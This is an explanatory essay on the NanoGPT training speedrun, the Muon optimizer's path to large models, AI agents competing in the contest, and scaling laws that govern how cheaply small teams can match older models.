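The speedrun grew out of a project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, about a five-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Karpathy's program, llm.c, trained it in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Keller Jordan, a researcher, turned this into an open contest. Under the rules in its code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, the winner is whoever most quickly trains a language model on eight H100s to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

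The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For each token, the program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes −ln(p). It then averages this over the validation text:

loss = average of −ln(p)

A perfect predictor would score zero. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically assigns a probability of about 3.8 percent to the correct next token, as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

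On this fixed hardware the record has fallen from 45 minutes to seconds.

| Date | Record | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 6 |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 0.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 0.3 |
| March 2026 | 86 s | 0.19 |
| June 2026 | 79.7 s | 0.18 |
| October 2026 | 39.9 s | 0.09 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | 0.015 |

The first drop in the record time was the easiest. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, after contributors had applied a long list of optimisations. More improvements followed, many of which had not appeared anywhere outside the contest's code, although one reader commented under the post that they had taken the plateau to mean the contest was exhausted.

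Most records are small improvements. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists them, and a typical entry since January 2025 cuts the time by 0.3 to 3 percent. Contributors removed unneeded layers, changed how the batch size grows during training, and upgraded PyTorch, the software library the contest runs on. One PyTorch upgrade saved four seconds by itself. Several gains came from doing more of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, much as fast.ai had gone from 32 bits to 16. Larger jumps are rare, but a single submission that combined half a dozen changes cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds.

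Up to that point, contributors had made training 68 times faster without adding chips. Each run cost so little that almost anyone could take part. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, Karpathy's run cost $18 and a run in the spring of 2026 cost about 60 cents. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. In this competition, good ideas could clearly replace hardware in reaching a known level of performance.

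### Where the ideas came from

It is less clear that the ideas came from the small teams. In April 2026 METR published a breakdown of the 31-fold speedup achieved by March. A METR researcher, helped by the coding agent Claude Code, sorted every accepted submission by the source of its main idea. An "imported" idea is one the contributor took directly from a paper or software library, an "adapted" idea needed significant changes, and an "invented" idea originated in the speedrun.

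Speedups multiply, so the total is a product of the three:

6.7 (imported) × 3.0 (adapted) × 1.6 (invented) ≈ 31

Speedups multiply, so a logarithmic scale is the fair way to divide up the total gain. On that scale, imported ideas account for about 55 percent, adapted ideas for 32 percent and invented ones for 13 percent. Many of the best imported ideas were simple to implement. One record used FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool that speeds up the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another. Switching to it was the contributor's main task and gave a 30 percent speedup.

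METR also graded how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. But deep ideas became more common over time. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an invention, the Muon optimizer, which developers of much larger models have since adopted. From January 2025 to March 2026, a third of the records rested on inventions. The early contributors were catching up with published research, and once they had caught up, they had to invent more.

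The classification is one researcher's judgement, and the record history contains only the attempts that worked. The split also doesn't show how much computing went into the imported ideas before they reached the speedrun. Some may have taken little computing to find, as Howard would expect, while others came from organisations with large clusters. Either way, a contributor with eight rented GPUs was drawing on work that the wider field had made public.

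### The 6.7-second run and what it measures

The latest drop came from a different kind of change than the earlier ones. Herman Brunborg noticed that the GPUs did nearly all the work while the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle, and used those processors to build a very large lookup table of which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training text. During training and testing, the program looks up the most recent tokens and gives the network the most common continuations as hints, and the network learns how much weight to give them.

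Web text contains a lot of repetition. The validation set includes passages from *Moby-Dick*, the Book of Revelation and *The Merchant of Venice*. If the text so far is "If you prick us, do we not", the table can supply "bleed", even if the network has never trained on the play. Brunborg found that each of these passages appears one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model's loss on them is between 3.4 and 4.6, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 1 to 3 percent. With hints, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, or a probability of 83 to 97 percent. Most of the gain, though, comes from short stock phrases and ordinary text such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

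These easy tokens help so much because the target is an average loss. If hints bring a tenth of the tokens down to a loss of 0.1, the other nine-tenths only have to average 3.63 for the overall loss to be 3.28, and a network reaches 3.63 much sooner than 3.28.

Brunborg presents the run as the new world record. A time enters the official history when the contest's maintainers merge the submission into the shared code, and Brunborg's announcement alone does not show that they have.

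There is a good case for accepting it. The run reaches the required loss on the required machine, and its hints come from the training text, not the validation set, so the answers have not leaked. Looking things up is also a sensible way for a language model to work, since a network learns little from a passage it sees only once. There was precedent too, since earlier records had added small tables that store information about pairs of tokens, and the 39.9-second run included a table with 84.6 million rows.

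The case against the lookup tables is that reaching the target no longer shows what it used to. Karpathy chose 3.28 because GPT-2 small reaches it, and a network that got there by training alone had learned roughly as much about language as GPT-2 small had. A weaker network with a huge table can reach the same average and still be worse on any sentence that has no near-copy in the table. The record now partly measures how fast a machine can build and search an index of web text, which may be useful but is different from training a network quickly. Fast.ai's testing on whole photographs was a mild version of this problem, but here the effect is nearly sixfold. The record from before the lookup tables took over is a better guide to how much cheaper it has become to train a small language model. It implies a reduction of between 30-fold and 40-fold, while the latest time implies 400-fold.

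### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's contest tried to prevent this by limiting entries to 16 megabytes, far too little for a table built from billions of tokens. Entries also had to train in ten minutes on eight H100s. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with eight for uncompressed text. A lower score meant better prediction and better compression.

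Entrants still used lookup tables by building them from the test text as they went along. One entry from late March, *Normalized N-gram + Bayesian First-Match + Pre-Enrichment + XSA* (2026), claimed 0.39 bits per byte, against 1.15 for the same model without the table. An earlier version had claimed 0.27, but its probabilities did not add up to one, so the score was not a valid measure of compression. Participants then argued over what an entry may do during testing. They proposed, for example, that the prediction for each token should depend only on the text before it, and that the model should give a proper probability to every token in its vocabulary.

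The accepted results are very different. *Split-LR + N-gram Agreement + Full Hessian GPTQ + Brotli* (2026), an entry from 3 April, scored 1.108 with a 15.86-megabyte file, averaged over three runs. CodeSOTA's *Parameter Golf*, a copy of the official leaderboard, lists 48 accepted entries. The best scored 1.057, an improvement of less than 5 percent in a month, with many people working on the same small problem. It still used n-grams, but in a form that the organisers allowed.

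A training run in this contest used 1.3 GPU-hours, which cost about $4 at $3 per GPU-hour. Entrants could not improve their ranking by using a bigger cluster for the final run, but wealthy entrants could afford more attempts.

### AI agents as contestants

The speedrun can also test how well AI systems do research, because the scores are public and each human improvement is recorded. An AI agent is a model that works on its own, here by writing code, starting training runs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested agents on 19 tasks. In each, they started with the code behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next, sometimes with hints ranging from rough code to a paper-like description. The agents of the time struggled with these tasks.

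Within a year, agents were setting records themselves. METR found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI system alongside a human. Each system came from a small company that had built it for this kind of research. One of them, Station, found a bug that human contributors had missed for months: one of the settings in the training code had no effect. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate in depth, but no shallower than a random sample of recent human ones. It is unknown how many failed attempts came first, or how much the human partners guided the systems.

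In June 2026 the company Recursive used AI to cut the main record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post by Yiping Wang that Backlist (2026) collected. Brunborg's record list has no 77.34-second entry and goes from 79.2 seconds to 76.26, so other contributors may have overtaken Recursive before its version was added.

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing and trains open models, ran the most informative experiment, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). It gave two AI agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, about two weeks on idle machines. They worked on the optimizer track, where the network and data are fixed and entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns the measured error into a correction for each parameter) and its settings. The score is the number of steps needed to reach the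 target. Claude reached it in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human result at the time.

The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining published methods, but poor at coming up with new ideas. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The Claude record relied heavily on Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer that a human contributor had posted during the contest. Claude found it only because the team had to restart the agent, which then looked at the latest submissions. Claude also kept stopping to ask for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in the first session. Codex never stopped, but could spend hours on one small group of settings. The team stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

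### The cost of a run and the cost of a search

Prime Intellect is unusual in reporting how much computing the whole search took. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 per run, on H200s, a somewhat newer chip than the H100. At $3 per GPU-hour, the average run cost about $4 and the search about $42,000. These figures exclude the computing used to run the agents themselves, which processed 23.9 billion tokens, and everything human contributors had spent on the ideas the agents borrowed.

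The search took 10,000 times as much compute as the resulting run, which beat the human record by 60 steps, or 2 percent. Finding the recipe for fast.ai's 18-minute run probably took a similarly large multiple of that run's compute.

The gap also changes who benefits from such research. If the 2 percent saving carried over to larger models and each step took as long as before, a search that used 14,000 GPU-hours would have to be applied to training runs totaling at least 700,000 GPU-hours to save as much compute as it used. A hobbyist training GPT-2 would never reach that total, but a company that uses millions of GPU-hours on a single model would save several times what the search used. Large companies therefore have reason to run searches that nobody else would, even when the experiments are small. This supports Clark's side of the argument about research, though it depends on small-scale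 gains carrying over to large scale, which is far from certain.

Better agents may need fewer experiments. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 153 runs by 18 models on the same track, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Human contributors had by then reduced the record to 2,600. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 after 811 experiments over nearly nine days, achieving 82 percent of the human improvement over the baseline. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, reached 2,920 after 292 experiments, slightly better than the May agents had managed with 10,000. If each experiment used as much computing as in May, Opus 5 needed about 400 GPU-hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older agents, since the newer models may have seen more of the published tricks in their training data.

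The number of experiments explains little of the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ran 489 and got down only to 3,232 steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963, more than any other model, and finished at 3,042. This fits Howard's view that a good experimenter matters more than a fast computer. But the good experimenters in this contest are themselves products of large-scale training, which is a problem for his argument. Prime Intellect had to rent Fable 5 from Anthropic, much as fast.ai rented its GPUs from Amazon. The suppliers did face at least some competition, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished ten steps behind Opus 5.

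## Whether methods found on small models work on large ones

A training-speed competition is relevant to frontier AI only if its winning methods still help developers who use thousands of times more compute. As models grow, a method's advantage may hold steady, shrink or widen. If it widens, the method helps developers with the most compute most, and a small team that tests it may see no benefit. The best-documented case is Muon, an optimizer that speedrunners invented on small models and a company later used to train a trillion-parameter model.

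### How Muon works

Keller Jordan, who started the NanoGPT speedrun, developed Muon in 2024 with six collaborators. According to its PyPI page, Muon cut the record time for training a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94 percent accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single A100 GPU, and made the NanoGPT record 1.35 times faster.

An optimizer works from the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as each parameter changes. AdamW, the standard optimizer, treats every parameter separately. It averages the recent gradients and divides the average by their typical size, so that a parameter with small but steady gradients still moves. Muon instead works on whole matrices, the grids of numbers in which a network stores most of its parameters. Each update has three steps:

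1. Muon averages the gradients. For each matrix of parameters it keeps a running sum M, in which older gradients count for less: M ← μM + G, where G is the newest gradient and μ is a number below one.
2. It replaces M with a nearby orthogonal matrix. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength, and in an orthogonal matrix all the strengths equal one. Finding that matrix exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates it. It divides M by its overall size to get a matrix X, then applies the following formula five times: X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. This is a Newton-Schulz iteration, and it needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.
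3. Muon multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

Each application of the formula turns a pattern of strength s into one of strength as + bs³ + cs⁵. A pattern that starts at 0.01 goes to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. One that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77, so two patterns that differed fifty-fold come out nearly equal. The usual explanation for Muon's speed is that a few strong patterns dominate an ordinary gradient, and evening out the strengths lets the network learn from the weaker ones too.

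### From the speedrun to a trillion parameters

In a modest first test of whether the speedrun's methods would carry over to larger models, speedrunners enlarged the model twelvefold, to 1.5 billion parameters. They matched the largest version of GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for the baseline recipe. The saving came from the whole speedrun recipe, of which Muon was only one part.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, ran a much larger test. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after two changes, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss.

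One change was to add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without it, some parameters grew too large over a long run. Speedrunners had no reason to discover this, because on their small model ordinary weight decay did more harm than good.

The other change corrected the size of the updates. A typical entry in an n × n orthogonal matrix is about 1/√n. That is 0.036 for the 768-wide matrices of GPT-2 small and 0.014 for a 5,120-wide matrix, so the same learning rate moves each parameter of the larger model less than half as far. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2√n, which makes a typical entry 0.2 at any width. This is close to the size of AdamW's updates, and according to PyTorch's documentation, developers can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay they already tuned for AdamW.

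Moonshot used this version to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters, uses 3 billion at a time and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 followed in July 2025, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token, and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text. Its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the counting method OpenAI used for AlexNet. Karpathy's original GPT-2 run used at most 2 × 10¹⁹, so Muon had now been used in a run with more than 100,000 times as much compute.

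Muon needed another fix because training became unstable. The technical report *Kimi K2* describes one called QK-clip, which limits the scores that a Transformer uses to decide how strongly one token should influence another. With QK-clip, the loss never spiked during pretraining. In early experiments for Motif 3, another large model, the same idea shrank some parameters faster than training could restore them, until they were nearly zero. *Motif 3* (2026) also describes difficulty fitting Muon's running sums into GPU memory and dividing the orthogonalising work among many GPUs. *Dion* (2025) estimates that Muon would in theory add only 0.5 percent more computation for a model with 405 billion parameters, but the software available at the time made GPUs repeat one another's work.

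A contestant with eight GPUs would face almost none of these problems. A small community found the idea, and companies with large clusters did the engineering that made it usable at scale.

### How much Muon saves on large models

Moonshot's decision to use Muon for an expensive training run is good evidence that its engineers trusted the method. It doesn't show how much Muon saved, because nobody has trained a second Kimi K2 with AdamW for comparison. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, also used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model. LMSYS (2025) lists the benefits as faster convergence and larger batches but gives no figures.

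Controlled comparisons disagree about the size of the gain. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW on models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters, a far smaller saving than Moonshot's factor of two. Wen, Hall and colleagues ran the most careful study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately, one setting at a time, on models of up to about half a billion parameters. They then used the pattern in the best settings to choose those for a model of 1.2 billion parameters.

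Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models, with about 0.1 billion parameters, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better answers, and its model averaged 66.98 percent on ten standard tests, compared with 67.15 percent for the AdamW model. A formula fitted to 16 of the runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but Wen and colleagues did not train a model that large.

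New optimizers often look better than they are because researchers tend to tune the new method and leave the old one at settings from earlier work. For one widely copied AdamW recipe, changing the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those reported for several rival optimizers over AdamW.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) shows how much the speedrun can overstate a method's advantage. On the speedrun's optimizer track, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach the target and Muon took 3,325, a 1.7-fold advantage. At 1.2 billion parameters, with careful tuning, ordinary Muon was again only about 10 percent faster than AdamW. Hyperball, a modified version that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed, was 20 to 30 percent faster, and its lead grew with longer training. It also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though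 the settings for both were chosen by hand. This suggests that Muon's advantage shrinks at larger sizes because of flaws in the original recipe, which further work can fix.

Evidence from larger models is more favourable to Muon than the 7-billion prediction. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on two mixture-of-experts models that use 3 billion and 8 billion parameters per token, in runs of about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving as batches grew, while AdamW did not. Large clusters need large batches, so this advantage helps a large company more than a team with one machine.

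All these comparisons stop before fine-tuning, but most people use fine-tuned models. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW gives a better model than Muon after fine-tuning, and that the larger the model, the fewer tokens per parameter this takes. A contest scored on pretraining loss would not measure this difference.

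Small refinements can fail after a much smaller increase in scale. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) applied Muon to Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer. Extending Muon to some additional parameters lowered the loss by 0.0076 in a pilot with 200 million tokens. With 2.6 billion tokens, 13 times as many, the same extension raised the loss. The two experiments also used different training text, so scale may not be the only reason.

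### Who gained from Muon

Jordan's group made Muon freely available. Moonshot AI then released Moonlight's parameters and its own Muon code, which uses less memory and less communication between GPUs. PyTorch now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's, and NVIDIA supports Muon in its software for training large models. Anyone with a single GPU can use all of this for free.

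As with the AI agents' 2 percent gain on the optimizer track, though, the saving is largest for whoever uses the most compute. The final run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), so a 1.1-fold speedup there would save about 250,000. The best-known beneficiaries so far are Chinese developers of open-weight models, which were trying to catch up with richer American laboratories. The American laboratories rarely publish their training methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much they gained.

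### Methods that help more at larger scale

Muon's advantage seems to hold or shrink as models grow, but other methods become more valuable, including the most important one of the past decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some loss and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. A method is scale-independent if f is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f changes with C.

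Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, including newer activation functions (the simple formula applied to each unit's output), ways of normalising the numbers inside the network, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all of them together gave only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap.

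They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters. At a loss of 3.4 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at the better loss of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the reducible part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−α) for the LSTM and C^(−β) for the Transformer, with β larger than α, setting the two losses equal gives

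f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. The gain therefore rises without limit as compute rises.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, gives

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of data and model size) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Only the last factor is independent of scale. Measured logarithmically, the first two account for 88 percent of the gain. A builder who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones.

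The weak point of the 2023 estimate is the extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude, and an error of 0.1 in the exponent 1 − α/β would change the answer about threefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called such an extrapolation heroic and noted that the gain might grow at a different rate at larger scales. Ho was discussing an earlier version of the paper, which gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, and thought that better training data probably also explains much of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs as researchers have tuned Transformers, and that better settings might narrow the gap. It is easier to believe that the gap widens with scale than that it reaches 3,360-fold, because the widening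 appears within the range they tested.

The result is partly good news for small teams. If most of the smaller improvements give the same gain at any scale, a trick found on one GPU is just as useful on a large cluster. These gains are small, though, and they measure only the arithmetic saved. They exclude speedups from software that does the same arithmetic faster, which also count in a speedrun.

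Scale-dependence also matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without any more chips. If new methods help mainly when compute grows, a fixed supply of chips would allow less progress than the past record suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. Davidson gives the example of a mixture-of-experts design that cuts compute use 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵. All the numbers in the essay are invented, including these and those in the next paragraph.

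Suppose a company's best model used 10²⁵ FLOP last year and 3 × 10²⁵ this year, and last year's methods would need 10²⁶ to match the new model. The new methods then look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company can use the new methods to train a model with only last year's 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the real gain is 2.5 times, not much less than 3.3. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over short periods like this, and asks them to publish the data.

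Davidson's and Gundlach's conclusions can both be right. Compute grows only a few-fold between a company's successive measurements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare methods across a decade in which it grew by many orders of magnitude. A frontier company loses little if its chips stay fixed for a year, but a small team that stays at small scale for ten years misses most of the benefit of newer methods.

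Published estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts vary widely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both papers found that the gain rises with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a constant factor of two, so they may have understated how much progress depends on scale.

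### Howard's list at scale

Howard's examples of ideas that didn't need a large computer are a useful test, because researchers now know how well they work in large models. They include ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, and Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, as well as dropout, batch normalisation and the LSTM.

Adam has lasted best. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the simpler method before it is less than twofold and appears to be the same at every scale, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use AdamW. ReLU and batch normalisation are still used in modified forms, since many language models now use a smoother activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler kind of normalisation called RMSNorm. The Transformer outperforms the LSTM by a margin that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off even in their LSTM, because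 there is little danger of memorising when web text is plentiful, and the loss improved noticeably.

Howard was therefore right that people with modest computers found these ideas. But two of the five lost their value in large language models, and small experiments could not easily have shown which two. The Transformer's inventors also used modest hardware, training every model in their paper on one machine with eight GPUs.

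### Finding a method and proving it

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
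|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention (faster attention code) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

At full speed, one H100 could repeat all the Transformer paper's experiments in about 11 hours. Barnett found that researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, could have produced about half of the 36 innovations. This strongly supports Howard, although only seven of the 36 came from academic groups.

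Nine innovations used almost no FLOP, but a small team could not necessarily have developed all of them. ZeRO, a way to divide a model's memory among many chips, took hardly any training to check because it leaves the mathematics unchanged. Its inventors still needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s to show that it worked.

Barnett's totals include only published successes. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each idea built on and most of the later work to confirm that a method helps at scale. That later work can be substantial, as it was for Muon, which went through Moonshot's scaling study and the repairs for Kimi K2 after Jordan's original work. On the other hand, the researchers might have found some of the same methods with less compute if they had been forced to economise.

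Josephson draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the history. His team tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and three of them together gave a 3.5-fold gain. But he argues that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. On the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a reader commented that researchers first found all three of Josephson's largest examples, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, with about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The reader added that his only experiment on a scale-dependent method could not settle the matter. It tested whether multi-query attention lowers the training loss, but the method is meant to save memory when a model runs.

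Barnett's figure for the Transformer suggests that these ideas can begin with little compute, but Josephson's argument is stronger on what it takes to prove that they work at large scale. Researchers can sometimes predict a method's benefit at large scale by testing it at several small sizes and extending the curve. However, Wen and colleagues used this approach to predict that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with later results on larger models. Josephson adds that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects without a full training run.

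Limited hardware can also hide a good method. Wen and colleagues compared their results with another group's benchmark, in which Muon lost to improved versions of AdamW. The other group worked mostly on one to eight H100s, where researchers tend to use small batches, and Muon does better with large ones. Forethought argues that a laboratory with enough compute needs less skill to notice an improvement that depends on scale, because at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

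Developing new methods is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed substantial computing, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips got cheaper. If that continued, the typical paper in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP. Even with the chips running at full speed, that would take about 280,000 H100-hours, or more than $800,000 at $3 an hour.

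## Scaling laws: why a fixed level gets cheap while the frontier gets dearer

Training a GPT-2-sized model or an ImageNet classifier has become very cheap, while the largest developers spend more on each new model. Both trends follow from how a model's error falls as compute grows, and from improvements in chips and methods that large and small teams largely share.

### What ten times more compute buys

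Researchers who train one kind of network at many sizes find that its error falls along a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law:

error = a × C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. The constant a sets the height of the curve and depends on the data and the network. The exponent α sets how quickly error falls as compute grows. "Error" here means the avoidable part of the validation loss. The full loss also includes a fixed floor, because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable.

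Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the best-known early scaling laws for language models in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022 after finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. With a better balance between model size and training text, error fell faster as compute grew. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts α at 0.057 for the 2020 law and 0.155 for the 2022 one, with a = 1,070 and a floor of 1.7.

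Under the 2022 law, ten times more compute multiplies the avoidable error by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, whatever the starting point. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has an avoidable error of 0.20, and one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has 0.14. The total loss falls from 1.90 to 1.84, which raises the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from 14.9 to 15.8 percent. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.04. Halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times more compute under the 2022 law and would take about 190,000 times more under the 2020 law.

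A small change in loss can still make a large difference to a user, because most useful answers need many correct tokens in a row. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) approximate the chance of getting a whole answer right as e^(−error × T), where T is the number of tokens. For a ten-token answer, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises that chance from 13 to 24 percent.

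### Reinforcement learning and compute spent while answering

These laws describe pretraining, but developers now also improve models in two other ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other is letting the model use more compute on each question, for example by reasoning at length or making several attempts.

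Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, combine both techniques. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Nobody outside the laboratories can fit a reliable scaling law to reinforcement learning, because developers publish too little about the compute it takes. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing this compute at their current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computers.

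Using more compute to answer a question also has diminishing returns. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and a test can check whether a solution is correct. The chance that at least one attempt is correct is 65 percent with ten independent attempts and 99.5 percent with fifty. Beyond that, more attempts add almost nothing. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, the score rises more slowly but still flattens out.

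In one popular model, which Gundlach and colleagues adopt, training compute and inference compute are interchangeable. A developer can halve the compute used for each answer and get the same performance by doubling the training compute. A small team can therefore make up for a cheaper training run by using more compute for each answer, which raises its inference bill.

### How long a small team has to wait

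Suppose that reaching some fixed level of performance costs B today, and that better chips and methods divide the cost by r each year. After t years the cost is B/r^t. A team with a budget of b can afford it when B/r^t = b, and solving for t gives the wait:

t = ln(B/b) / ln(r)

Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's figures for GPT-2, which give one value of r. OpenAI trained the model in 2019 on 32 TPUs for 168 hours at $8 per TPU-hour, for about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy beat its average score on 22 tests with a run that took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, so r is about 2.5 per year. Many of the improvements behind Karpathy's run came from the NanoGPT speedrun.

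Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 provides a rough check on the formula. It cost $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. With r = 2.5, the formula predicts that a team with that budget would wait 4.5 years, and the real wait was about five. But the cost fell unevenly, by a factor of about 2.3 a year until 2024 and by at least three a year after that.

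GPT-4 reportedly cost roughly $100 million to train. With r = 2.5, a team with $1 million would have to wait ln(100)/ln(2.5), or about five years, to afford a run that matches it. The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a team with $100,000 would wait only two and a half years longer.

### Faster and slower estimates of r

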